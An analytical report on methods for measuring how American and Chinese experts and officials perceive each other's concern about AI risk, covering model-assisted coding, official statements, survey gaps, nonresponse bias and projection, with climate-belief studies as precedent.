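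The same error rates would greatly inflate the count for a rare category. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements say that the rival is unconcerned. The model would correctly flag 46 of them and wrongly flag 197 others, so a researcher who trusted it would report 24 percent instead of 5. But if people then read the 243 flagged statements and removed the false ones, they would recover 46 of the 50 while reading only about a quarter of the statements. For second-order statements, the best use of a model is probably to flag candidates for people to check.

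Researchers need people to check a model's labels separately in each language. If the model wrongly flags 20 percent of Chinese statements and 10 percent of American ones as calling the rival country unconcerned about AI risk, Chinese officials will appear to make that claim more often than American officials even when the true rates are the same.

Even fairly accurate language models can lead researchers to false conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Large Language Model Hacking* by repeating 37 coding tasks from published social science. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels and used these to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and small ones about half the time. The most common error was missing a real difference. A researcher could also easily abuse the method by choosing among models and rewording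 the instructions, which could produce a "significant" difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed.

Baumann and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and better ones should make fewer mistakes. But they found that a model's accuracy explained relatively little of the risk of a wrong conclusion, and that results near the threshold of statistical significance were the least reliable. A small difference between what Chinese and American officials say about each other would be such a result. Using 100 human labels alone often prevented false discoveries better than using 100,000 model labels. They recommend registering the model and its instructions in advance and reporting every combination tried.

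When a model's label differs from a human's, the cause may be the codebook. Tai and Li suggest finding the category with the worst errors and reading five to ten of the disputed passages. The model may have misapplied a clear rule, the human label may be wrong, or the rule may be unclear. Only an unclear rule justifies rewriting the codebook, and researchers should test the new wording on passages they set aside at the start. In trials on political violence in Pakistan and on the European summits, rewriting reduced the errors it targeted. In a study of second-order beliefs, this check would quickly reveal that a codebook lacks a clear rule for "pretext."

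### Two studies of what each country says

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by leading technical experts and policymakers. For China, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then used the results to find more keywords, such as the terms for "existential risk" and "alignment." They favored officials, and academics at institutions that advise the government. Their American search was similar and favored policymakers and statements made to government bodies. They kept statements that acknowledged extreme risks or safety and security threats, and did not try to describe the debate over how likely those are.

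Statements from both China and the United States express concern about AI that rapidly improves itself or escapes human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. In Washington, Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore. The clearest difference was that Chinese documents also treated politically forbidden content as a safety problem.

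Wasil and Durgin call their method subjective and say it was not meant to be systematic. They searched for people who acknowledge the danger, so finding such people in both countries doesn't show how common they are. The two countries are also represented by different kinds of speakers. In the section on safety, the Chinese quotations come from scholars and the standards committee, while the American ones come from nine members of Congress and two expert witnesses, one of whom, Yoshua Bengio, works in Montreal. The collection shows only that some people in both countries take the danger seriously.

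Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took a more systematic approach in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents from a policy database, a report on AI safety in China, and the publications of AI companies. They included only national-level government documents, mostly from 2023 onward, with exceptions for older Chinese rules and two draft laws by Chinese scholars. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

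Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and tagged passages by type of risk and type of regulation. An editor checked samples, but the team did not calculate an agreement statistic. Two team members then separately judged whether the countries' positions on each topic overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled their differences by discussion.

The overlap was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users' lack of information about them. It was moderate on five others, including bias and poor cybersecurity, and weak on privacy. On regulation, the countries overlapped strongly in wanting to consult a range of groups and to use AI to improve safety. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended official talks on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

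The category most relevant to catastrophe risk is "dangerous capabilities," where the team rated the overlap between Chinese and American documents as moderate. That rating combines subjects with very different levels of overlap. Overlap was fairly strong on AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. On AI that copies itself or evades human control, the team found some concern in Chinese documents but far more discussion in American ones. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that the two countries moderately agreed about loss of control.

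The makeup of the two samples also affects the comparison.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 30 | 14 |
| Coded passages | 241 | 189 |
| Passages from companies | 115 (48%) | 22 (12%) |
| Passages from government executive bodies | 57 (24%) | 161 (85%) |
| Passages from the Communist Party | 25 (10%) | none |

Nearly half the Chinese passages came from companies, while most of the American ones came from the executive branch, especially President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Some of the apparent differences between China and the United States could therefore be differences between companies and governments. President Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge, so the American half describes a policy that has ended.

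Neither study recorded what the senators think Beijing believes or what the standards committee thinks Washington believes, so neither measured second-order beliefs. The closest evidence in Siddiqui and colleagues is a Tencent white paper that refers to American tests of AI models, but the reference shows only that Tencent knew about the tests.

Other researchers have coded Chinese statements about the United States. In *Occidental Fall*, published by China Leadership Monitor, Joel Wuthnow examines how China's leaders, state media and foreign policy analysts assess American decline. He finds that they see the United States as a declining but dangerous power. Texts from the same three groups could be used to study whether China thinks Americans fear AI.

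### Why words may not show belief

Bessent made the May remark about Beijing's motives on American television. He may believe it, or he may have been reassuring viewers who see talks with China as weakness. American professionals told Cerny and Truex that they open with the threat from China before arguing for moderation, so even sincere advocates of talks can sound dismissive of Beijing. Coders who record what Bessent said can't see which audience he had in mind.

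Governments also use public statements to bargain. Xiaomeng Lu argues in the DigiChina forum that as Chinese models approach the best American ones, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign audiences' concerns, because those audiences may become customers. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Beijing backs CnAISDA, a Chinese counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, mainly to take part in global discussions. A government that is bargaining may also play down its fear, since admitting that it badly wants a pause would weaken its negotiating position.

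Censorship affects what outsiders can read. ChinaFile notes that a researcher who wants a Chinese leader's personal view can't interview the leader or read committee transcripts, and has to work from the *People's Daily* and scripted speeches. Xi made his most detailed earlier remarks on AI in closed Politburo study sessions, and Arcesati writes that outsiders saw only summaries. Silence is therefore hard to interpret. Siddiqui and colleagues mention a Chinese safety standard that included AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one draft but dropped them in a later one. Its drafters may have stopped worrying about such weapons, moved the subject to another document or decided not to discuss it in public.

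Some statements are also meant for more than one audience. Arcesati says Xi was addressing both his own country and the world in Shanghai. The newsletter AI Under Heaven, by an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls the conference a "shopfront" where China presents its products and its ideas on governance. Another DigiChina contributor, Johanna Costigan, thinks American policymakers will dismiss Xi's lines about respecting the diversity of civilizations, but says those lines were meant for developing countries, not for them. Officials in Washington who treat every sentence as a message to their government will misread many of them.

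### Collecting only the promising statements

Accounts of Xi's speech emphasized different parts of it. The report in Fortune (2026) began with his call for a global effort and his objection to "overstretching" national security, while DW led with his view that no single country should dominate AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, highlighted loss of control. American advisers who read only one of these accounts would form different ideas of what worries Xi, depending on which one they read.

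The stated purpose of MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is to compile statements that show a desire to coordinate on AI. The October version has 13 entries, including statements by Xi, a vice premier and individual scientists, and a standards committee's September framework. The list is useful for rebutting the claim that prominent Chinese figures never mention the danger of AI, because one genuine quotation is enough to disprove it.

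The memo can't show how typical its 13 quotations are. If officials and prominent scientists made 1,000 statements about AI, a collector could find 13 expressing fear whether 2 percent or 50 percent of the total did, and the memo would look the same either way. The quotations also aren't independent of each other, because one scientist, Yi Zeng, appears in four of them.

People who compile official statements also choose which parts of a speech to quote. MIRI quotes Xi's call for laws, monitoring and early warning so that AI is "always under human control." The memo omits the next sentence, in which Xi urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI. The first of his four main points, before any mention of risk, was about innovation, and he called AI a "rare, historic opportunity." Someone could also compile a list of discouraging signals from accurate quotes of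 the same speech.

The phrase that introduces a quotation can change its meaning. In July MIRI wrote that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control" before quoting him on "loss of control." By October MIRI had shortened the introduction to "warned." The later wording is safer, because Arcesati thinks it isn't yet clear that China's leaders worry about AI pursuing the wrong goals in the way that safety researchers abroad do. A coder should classify only Xi's quoted words.

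If researchers used the memo to measure Chinese concern, they would overestimate it, and accurate American estimates would look too low.

### When a statement is still evidence

An official statement is evidence of worry to the extent that a worried government is more likely to make it than an unworried one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing is seriously worried about losing control of AI. She guesses that a worried government would give a speech like Xi's 90 percent of the time, and that an unworried one that wants influence abroad would give it 60 percent of the time. The speech should raise her estimate from 50 to 60 percent, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

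A step that holds back a government's own companies should persuade her more. If a worried government had a 50 percent chance of forcing its companies to delay their best models, and an unworried one only a 10 percent chance, such a rule should raise her estimate of the chance that the government is worried from 50 to 83 percent. Another DigiChina contributor, Kendra Schaefer, expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can publish, so she may soon have such steps to look for. These steps can have other motives, though, and the more plausible those are, the weaker the evidence of worry. Chinese restrictions on open models, which the press has reported as a possibility, could reflect fear of the models or, as Arcesati points out, fear of leaking technology to rivals.

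Repetition adds evidence only if the statements are at least partly independent. Suppose a speech is 1.5 times as likely to come from a worried government as from an unworried one. Three separate speeches of this kind would raise the analyst's estimate that the government is worried from 50 to 77 percent, while three officials reading out the same approved paragraph would raise it only to about 60 percent. A change in the standard wording can be more revealing than repetition. Lu observes that Chinese leaders used to put safety at the end of a speech or in a catch-all phrase, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai and had discussed it at more length than usual at a science conference days earlier. China specialists have long read statements this closely, and Miller argues that patient readers can still learn from doing so, despite the great changes in Chinese media.

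A government's orders to its own officials deserve particular weight because they are supposed to act on them. The collection by Sun and colleagues contains such orders, but it ends in March 2023, before most of the current debate about advanced AI.

The most convincing evidence of second-order beliefs might be an action that makes sense only if a government expects its rival to act in a particular way. In the slowdown game described earlier, a government gains by slowing only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to slow as well. If those payoffs hold, slowing first would reveal more about a government's view of its rival than televised remarks would. Racing would reveal much less, since a government might race because it distrusts its rival or because it isn't worried about AI.

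## Calculating the perception gap

Speeches and actions can suggest that one side misjudges the other, but they can't show by how much. For that, researchers need an estimate from one side and a benchmark from the other. Each direction has its own formula:

American gap = mean American estimate of the Chinese share − share measured among the Chinese

Chinese gap = mean Chinese estimate of the American share − share measured among the Americans

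In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) calculate the same difference for each person. The mean of these differences is the group's gap.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers survey 100 Chinese AI experts, and 60 of them call loss of control a top priority. The researchers then ask 100 American experts what percentage of Chinese experts would say this. The Americans' estimates average 35 percent, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

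Both figures come from samples, so other respondents would have produced slightly different ones. The standard error measures how far a sample's figure typically falls from the figure for the whole group.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American gap | 35 − 60 | −25 points |
| Standard error of the American mean | 25 / √100 | 2.5 points |
| Standard error of the Chinese share | √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049 | 4.9 points |
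| Standard error of the gap | √(2.5² + 4.9²) | 5.5 points |
| 95 percent margin | 1.96 × 5.5 | 10.8 points |
| 95 percent interval | −25 ± 10.8 | −36 to −14 points |

The interval excludes zero, so chance in drawing the two samples is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

Most of the uncertainty in the gap comes from the benchmark. The squared standard errors are 6.25 for the American mean and 24 for the Chinese share, so the Chinese share contributes 79 percent of the total. Each Chinese expert answers only yes or no, and these answers vary more than the Americans' estimates (a standard deviation of 49 points, compared with 25). Surveying 300 more Americans would reduce the standard error of the gap only from 5.5 to 5.1 points, while surveying 300 more Chinese experts would reduce it to 3.5, though Chinese respondents are usually harder for a foreign team to recruit.

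Treating the 60 percent as exact would give an interval of −30 to −20, less than half as wide as it should be. Geiger and colleagues took their benchmarks from a separate YouGov survey of roughly 1,000 to 1,300 people per country, with margins of error of up to about 3 points, and ran extra tests to allow for this sampling error. That survey was also two years older than the estimates, so any change in opinion over those two years would have counted as misperception.

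If the target group is small, the benchmark is more precise than the table suggests. If the 100 Chinese respondents had come from a group of only 150 regulators, the standard error of their share would be 2.8 points instead of 4.9, because the survey would have missed only 50 of them.

The same study can also measure how accurately the Chinese experts estimate American views. Suppose 40 of the 100 Americans call loss of control a top priority, while the Chinese experts estimate 30 percent on average, also with a standard deviation of 25. The Chinese gap is −10, with an interval of about −21 to +1, so it is unclear whether the Chinese experts underestimate American concern. These results do not show that Americans are worse at judging their counterparts, because the two gaps differ by 15 points and the margin of error on that difference is at least 15 points.

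### If worried experts are more likely to respond

The standard error covers only the luck of the draw. It assumes that worried and unworried experts were equally likely to respond.

Suppose the researchers invited 1,000 Chinese experts, of whom 400 consider loss of control a top priority. If 15 percent of those 400 and 6.7 percent of the other 600 respond, the survey receives 60 answers from the first group and 40 from the second. The survey result is then 60 percent, although the true share is 40 percent, because concerned experts were 2.25 times as likely to respond. Measured against the true share, the American gap is −5 points instead of −25, and with the same margin of about 11 points, its interval includes zero.

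If *s* is the share of respondents who are concerned, and concerned experts were *k* times as likely as other experts to respond, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

| Concerned experts' likelihood of responding, relative to others | True Chinese share | American gap |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 75% | −40 |
| Equally likely | 60% | −25 |
| 1.5 times | 50% | −15 |
| 2.25 times | 40% | −5 |
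| 2.8 times | 35% | 0 |
| 4 times | 27% | +8 |

More responses wouldn't correct the estimate. If the researchers invited 10,000 experts and 1,000 responded in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 60 percent, but its standard error would be smaller, so the wrong answer would look more certain.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, shows how severe this can be. Chooi compared a survey of 60,000 Americans with the result of the 2024 presidential election. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but before weighting, each was worth only about as much as a random sample of 12 to 22 people for estimating Donald Trump's vote share. Chooi uses a formula that Meng published in 2018:

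error = *r* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × standard deviation

Here *r* is the correlation between responding and holding the view, and *f* is the fraction of the population that responds. Among the 1,000 invited Chinese experts, *f* is 0.1, so the square root is 3, and the standard deviation is 49 points. A correlation of only about 0.14 would therefore produce an error of 20 points. By Chooi's measure, the 100 responses at that correlation are about as accurate as a random sample of six.

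Pollsters can check their surveys against election results. Chooi used the size of the bias in 2016 to correct the 2024 survey, which reduced the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. There is no equivalent count of Chinese experts' views on AI, so researchers have to look for bias in other ways.

One way to check for nonresponse bias is to compare the people who responded with those who didn't. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) does this using field, publications, citations, years in research and earlier work with AI, which were known for everyone contacted. It then gives more weight to answers from the kinds of scientists who rarely responded. This corrects the result only if those who responded hold similar views to scientists of the same kind who didn't. If worried professors respond more often than unworried professors with the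 same publication record, the bias remains.

Researchers can also follow up with people who didn't respond. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted in 2025) describes an older survey on when machines would reach human-level intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire," which suggests that skeptics may have been underrepresented. The researchers picked 28 nonrespondents at random and urged them by email to respond, but only three did, too few to show whether skeptics were underrepresented.

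Vague invitations, like those for the 2023 survey of AI researchers, are only a partial remedy. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers told invited AI experts only that the survey was related to AI, but just 6.2 percent of those invited ended up in the sample, so other kinds of selection could easily have shaped it.

When none of this is conclusive, researchers can calculate how different the nonrespondents would have to be to overturn the result. *Worst Case Resistance Testing* (2023) develops tests of this kind. In the example, if none of the 900 Chinese experts who didn't respond were concerned, the true share would be 6 percent, and if all of them were, it would be 96 percent, so the American gap could be anywhere from +29 to −61 percentage points. That range is too wide to be useful, but it is informative that the gap would disappear if 290 of the 900, or 32 percent,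 were concerned. A reader who thinks the share is lower than that can conclude that Americans overestimate Chinese concern.

Selection can also distort trends. *Big data, big problems* (2021) uses a simple model of vaccination surveys to show that when one group responds more often than another, the bias changes as the true rate changes. Likewise, if concerned Chinese experts are always 2.25 times as likely to respond as unconcerned ones, and the true share of concerned experts rises from 10 to 40 percent, the survey would show a rise from 20 to 60 percent. Americans whose estimates correctly rose by 30 points would seem to be falling behind.

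### The pull towards 50 percent

The Americans' answers may not match their beliefs either. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to give an answer closer to the middle than the evidence they have in mind would suggest. If each American moves her answer 30 percent of the way towards 50, then

stated estimate = 0.7 × belief + 0.3 × 50

A stated 35 percent therefore reflects a belief of (35 − 15) / 0.7, or about 29 percent. Calculated from this belief instead of the stated answer, the American gap is −31 percentage points instead of −25. The Chinese benchmark does not need this correction because those experts reported their own views. If the pull and the unequal response rates both occurred, the belief would be 29 percent and the true share 40 percent, so the gap would be −11 points.

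The pull hides part of the gap in this example, but it can also create one. An American who knew that 90 percent of Chinese experts were concerned would say 78 and appear to underestimate the share by 12 points. If she knew that 10 percent were concerned, she would say 22 and appear to overestimate it by 12. If she knew the measured share of 60 percent, she would say 57, so the pull could account for only 3 of the 25 points in this example.

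*Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) found this pattern in a poll of 11,527 people in 14 countries, who estimated what percentage of their compatriots were immigrants, Christians, over 65 and so on. People overestimated small groups or underestimated large ones in 95 of 98 cases. Allowing for this pull toward the middle reduced the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6, and in 43 cases it reversed the error's direction. For example, people in every country overestimated the share of immigrants, but in most countries their estimates were lower than the pull alone would predict.

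Landy and colleagues apply the pull to log odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), rather than to percentages. Their formula also gives a belief of about 29 percent in the example with the same 30 percent pull. The two methods differ more for rare views. If an American correctly believes that 2 percent of her counterparts hold a view, the simple formula predicts that she will say 16 percent, while the log-odds formula predicts 6 percent. A study of a rare view should report both predictions.

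The pull towards 50 percent doesn't explain every error. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) reports experiments in which 45 percent of the faces shown to participants were Black, yet participants' average estimates were above 50 percent. A pull towards 50 percent can't raise an estimate above 50. Kardosh and Sklar argue that members of minorities also stand out in perception and memory. Similarly, if the American press often quoted a few alarmed Chinese scientists, Americans could come to really believe that such scientists were common, and subtracting the pull wouldn't remove that error.

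To estimate the strength of the pull, researchers could ask the same Americans for several percentages with known answers, such as the share of papers at an AI conference with an author in China. The answers should range from very low to very high. The pull probably varies between people. *Cognitive Uncertainty* proposes that uncertainty makes people compress probabilities towards 50:50, so the answers of an American who knows little about China may need a larger correction than a specialist's. Carlson and Hill point out that common survey questions don't separate uncertainty from inaccuracy, which is another reason to ask for a range as well as a single figure.

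Giving people reference points instead can make their estimates less accurate overall. In a 2025 experiment, YouGov told half of its 3,906 American respondents how many people 3 percent and 20 percent of US adults would be. This lowered estimates for both small and large groups. Estimates of the number of transgender people became more accurate, but those for pet and car owners became less accurate, and total error rose.

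### Testing for projection

Americans may underestimate Chinese concern because they aren't very concerned themselves and assume others are like them. To test this, researchers compare each American's estimate with her own view.

| American experts | Number | Mean estimate of the Chinese share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call loss of control a top priority | 40 | 47% | −13 |
| Do not | 60 | 27% | −33 |
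| All | 100 | 35% | −25 |

The concerned Americans' estimates are 20 points higher, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation between an American's own view and her estimate is 0.39.

That doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Dawes (1999) argues that a person can validly use her own attitude as one observation when estimating how common it is. Suppose an American knows nothing about other experts' views, so that every share from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely to her, and she thinks Chinese experts are much like herself. She should estimate that 67 percent of them are concerned if she is concerned, and 33 percent if she isn't. Her own view should matter less as she learns more about theirs. If she knew what 17 randomly chosen Chinese experts thought, her own view should change her estimate by only 5 points.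 A 20-point difference is therefore reasonable among people who know little about China, but too large among those who have talked to many Chinese experts. A survey should ask respondents which group they belong to.

The sensible inference can still be badly wrong. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, people tended to think that about two-thirds of others would answer as they had, even on questions where almost nobody did. Researchers could detect this error only by comparing the estimates with the actual answers.

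*The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) uses a stricter test, based on whether people's own views correlate with their *errors*. This requires several items, because with only one, the same benchmark is subtracted from every estimate, so people's own views correlate with their errors exactly as they do with their estimates. Two more invented Americans, F and G, both consider cyberattacks and loss of control top priorities, but not the other two risks.

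| Risk | Chinese experts who call it a top priority | F's estimate (error) | G's estimate (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70% | 65% (−5) | 80% (+10) |
| Loss of control | 60% | 55% (−5) | 75% (+15) |
| False information | 40% | 35% (−5) | 25% (−15) |
| Job losses | 30% | 25% (−5) | 20% (−10) |

Both give higher estimates for the risks they prioritize themselves. F is right to do so because she shares the Chinese majority's priorities, and her errors are the same for all four risks. Only G relies too much on her own views, overestimating support for her own priorities by an average of 12.5 points and underestimating support for the others by the same amount.

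Krueger and Clement had 122 students estimate how many people would agree with each of 40 statements about personality. Students' own answers had an average correlation of 0.35 with their estimates but 0.16 with their errors. The simple test, which compares answers with estimates, would have made the bias look about twice as strong. The bias persisted even among students who were warned about it, shown the correct percentage after each estimate, or both.

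Americans may project less onto Chinese experts than onto each other. Krueger and Clement cite an earlier experiment in which students showed this bias when judging the general population or their own sex, but not the opposite sex. Less projection wouldn't necessarily mean smaller errors, since *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) finds that people misjudge outsiders much more than members of their own group.

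Projection can also occur without explaining the gap. In the example, even concerned Americans underestimate Chinese concern by 13 points. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports a similar pattern, in which estimates varied with people's own politics but every group studied underestimated support.

### Large errors behind a small gap

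Suppose half of the Americans had said 35 percent and the other half 85. Their mean would be 60, exactly the Chinese share, so the gap would be zero although every American was wrong by 25 points. The gap and the spread combine as follows:

(typical error)² = gap² + (standard deviation)²

In the main example, the typical American error is √(25² + 25²), or about 35 points. If the gap closed but the spread stayed the same, the typical error would still be 25 points. This matters because a president may hear one adviser's estimate rather than the average of 100 advisers' estimates.

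*Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* reports that website visitors underestimated the risk of meeting an infected person at an event by only 2.5 points on average, because many large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

A minority of respondents can produce a clear average gap. Geiger and colleagues found an average gap of −7.5 points in Indonesia, although fewer than half of the Indonesians underestimated how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change. The rest were accurate or too high, but the underestimates were large enough to make the average too low. A study should therefore report what share of respondents were too low, too high and roughly right, and decide beforehand how close counts as right.

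### Checking a published claim

1. Did the counterparts themselves supply the benchmark, and did both sides answer about the same item and the same named group at about the same time?
2. Does the interval include the benchmark's error? With 100 people on each side, a margin of only 5 points probably leaves it out.
3. How many counterparts declined to answer, and how much more likely would concerned ones have to be to respond before the gap vanished?
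4. What would a perfectly informed respondent have said, given the pull towards 50 percent?
5. If the study blames projection, did it relate people's own views to their errors on several items?
6. How large were individual errors, and in which direction did most people err?

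## What paired measurements on other subjects have found

*Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) is the closest precedent for a study of AI risk. It used six surveys to study what people in the United States and China thought others believed about climate change. Climate change poses a problem much like the one AI poses, because cutting emissions is costly and does little good unless other large countries cut theirs too.

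| Date | Respondents | Number | Whose views the reported estimates concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | US public | 1,815 | Americans |
| May 2014 | US workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks | 1,131 | Americans or Chinese people |
| February 2015 | Chinese public | 1,659 | Chinese people and Americans |
| March 2015 | US public | 2,073 | Americans and Chinese people |
| March 2015 | US scholars of international relations | 1,054 | Americans |
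| August 2016 | Staff of the US Congress | 108 | Americans |

In most of the surveys, respondents first said whether they agreed with a statement, such as "Global warming is happening." They then answered in the percentage format, typing a number from 0 to 100 to estimate "what percentage of the U.S. population would AGREE" with it, or what percentage of the Chinese population would. Because the American and Chinese publics also gave their own views, researchers could compare the estimates with the percentages who said they agreed.

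### Climate beliefs in the United States and China

People in both countries underestimated how many of their compatriots accepted the statements about climate change. In the United States, even those who accepted the statements underestimated the number.

Their estimates of the other country were also too low. In the 2015 survey, 98 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that global warming was happening, compared with 75 percent of Americans the year before. Yet the Americans on Mechanical Turk thought fewer Chinese people than Americans accepted the science. Mildenberger and Tingley chart these estimates without giving exact figures, but the chart's scale ends below 80 percent, so the Americans underestimated Chinese agreement by at least 18 points.

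Part of that gap could come from the pull towards 50 percent. If the pull were 30 percent, an American who knew the true figures would say 84 for China and 68 for the United States, so the pull alone would leave China ahead. The Americans put the two countries in the wrong order, which suggests that they did misjudge China.

The two benchmark surveys are not directly comparable, because only the American one offered a "don't know" option, and the 10 percent who chose it were counted as disagreeing. Among Americans who took a position, about 83 percent thought the world was warming, so the actual difference between the countries was probably smaller than the reported 98 percent against 75 percent. The Mechanical Turk workers were not a representative sample, and they gave their estimates nine months before the Chinese survey.

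The estimates about policy are harder to score. Americans estimated how many Chinese people would support action by the *United States*, such as signing a treaty to cut American emissions by 90 percent, but the Chinese respondents had said whether they supported the same action by China. A Chinese person could easily want America to cut its emissions and not want China to, so the Chinese answers can't be used to check the Americans' estimates. A survey on AI could make the same mistake by asking Americans whether Chinese officials favor "a pause" without saying which country would pause.

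Mildenberger and Tingley also found signs of projection. In March 2015, four months after the United States and China announced climate goals, 64 percent of Americans thought their own country would meet its goals. Those who thought so estimated this share at 59 percent, while those who doubted it estimated 40 percent. Weighted by group size, the average estimate was about 52 percent, or 12 points too low.

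Americans' own views made less difference when they estimated Chinese opinion. The same was true of Chinese respondents estimating American opinion on the policy questions, but their own views made hardly any less difference on whether the world was warming. That exception is based on very few people, since only 2 percent of the 1,659 Chinese respondents, or about 33, disagreed that the world was warming.

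The elites in the study were all American, and the reported results cover only their estimates of the American public. Forty-eight percent of the international relations scholars expected the United States to meet its climate goals, and 37 percent expected China to. Scholars who expected a country to succeed gave higher estimates of how many Americans agreed. Congressional staff had a reason to know what voters thought, but those who supported regulating carbon dioxide and those who opposed it both underestimated public support for it. The study therefore shows that expertise doesn't prevent people from misjudging opinion in their own country, but not how well American experts judge the views of Chinese experts.

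People seem to be better at guessing why others hold a view than at guessing how many do. Mildenberger and Tingley asked the Mechanical Turk workers to imagine colleagues who believed in climate change, or colleagues who didn't, and to write down the reasons they would give. Believers and skeptics wrote much the same things. The only clear difference was that believers were more likely to say other believers would cite scientific evidence. If the same is true of AI, an American official may be able to recite a worried Chinese scientist's arguments without knowing whether 10 percent or 70 percent of her colleagues share her view. But these workers were imagining fellow Americans, whose arguments they had heard for years.

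### What happens when people learn the true figure

In the March 2015 survey, Mildenberger and Tingley told a random subset of the Americans that 98 percent of the Chinese population believed global warming was happening. This raised support for the climate agreement by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was small but distinguishable from zero, and smaller among conservatives.

They then tried to find out why the information raised support. Everyone had estimated what percentage of Chinese citizens expected China to meet its goals, and people who read the 98 percent figure gave higher estimates. By the article's calculation, this change in second-order beliefs accounted for 0.09 of the 0.35 increase in support. That is about a quarter, although the article puts the share at nearly 40 percent.

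Either figure depends on strong assumptions. Someone who has just read "98%" may type a higher number next without having changed her mind. She may also take the figure as evidence that the climate is warming, which would change her first-order belief. And generally trusting people may expect China to comply and also favor treaties, so the estimate and the support could rise together without one causing the other. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the information changed opinions, but much weaker evidence that it did so by correcting a second-order belief.

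A 2025 study by Geiger and colleagues found less encouraging effects from such information. Its 3,653 participants in 11 countries estimated how common belief in human-caused climate change was among their compatriots. People in every country underestimated it, by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 points in Brazil. Telling participants the true figure had almost no effect on the climate action the researchers measured. The only slight change was in willingness to express a pro-climate opinion (estimate 0.05, interval −0.02 to 0.11), and it may have been due to chance.

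The two experiments corrected different beliefs. A person can save energy or donate to a campaign whatever her neighbors think, so learning that they agree with her gives her little reason to act differently. An agreement with China is worth less if China doesn't keep it, so learning what Chinese people think is directly relevant to whether to support one. On that reading, the American result is the better guide to AI. But it is only one result, about the public, which can't sign agreements, and Mildenberger and Tingley mention that an earlier attempt to change views by correcting second-order beliefs had failed.

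The slowdown game would predict small average effects anyway, because a correction changes a government's decision only if it moves the estimate across the two-thirds threshold. Correcting the estimates of 100 officials might therefore change the advice of only 10, and whether that matters depends on who those 10 are.

False beliefs about disagreement can also do harm during talks. Mildenberger and Tingley cite a 1993 experiment in which researchers led negotiators to think that their beliefs differed when they were similar, and the negotiators found it harder to cooperate. American and Chinese delegations that were both worried about AI, but each convinced that the other was not, would start from much the same position.

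### When a stereotype outweighs projection

Projection would lead worried people to overestimate how worried others are, but American foreign policy elites make a different kind of error about their own public. Between 2004 and 2024, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organization, ran seven pairs of foreign policy surveys. Each pair had one survey of the public and one of elites, including officials, congressional staff, academics, journalists and think tank researchers. Altogether, 13,687 members of the public gave their views on 24 questions, and 4,852 elites estimated what the public thought.

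The elites' average estimate was close to right on only one of the 24 questions, the one about using force to protect the oil supply. The correlation between their estimates and actual public support was 0.06, so the elites could barely tell popular policies from unpopular ones. In studies of domestic politics, the same correlation has ranged from 0.58 to 0.97.

In nearly all their errors, the elites underestimated how much the public wanted the United States to be involved in the world. An average of 80 percent of them underestimated public support for policies that would increase that involvement, and 93 percent overestimated support for policies that would reduce it. In 2018 and 2020, for example, at least 95 percent underestimated how many Americans thought trade was good for the economy.

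Elites who favored a policy gave higher estimates of its popularity than those who opposed it, so there was some projection. But both groups erred in the same direction. If projection had caused these errors, supporters would have overestimated the policy's popularity and opponents would have underestimated it. The researchers who analyzed the surveys concluded that elites share a stereotype of the public as isolationist (wanting the country to keep out of foreign affairs), and that this stereotype affects their estimates more than projection does.

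A 2018 experiment tested the explanation more directly. Elites and members of the public read about an African country that had invaded its neighbor and was killing civilians. Half learned that NATO supported military action against the invader, and half that NATO opposed it. Everyone said whether the United States should send forces and estimated how many Americans would favor doing so.

| | NATO opposed action | NATO supported action |
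|---|---|---|
| How far elites underestimated public support | 28 points | 43 points |
| Added error among elites with a strong isolationist stereotype | 8 points | 13 points |

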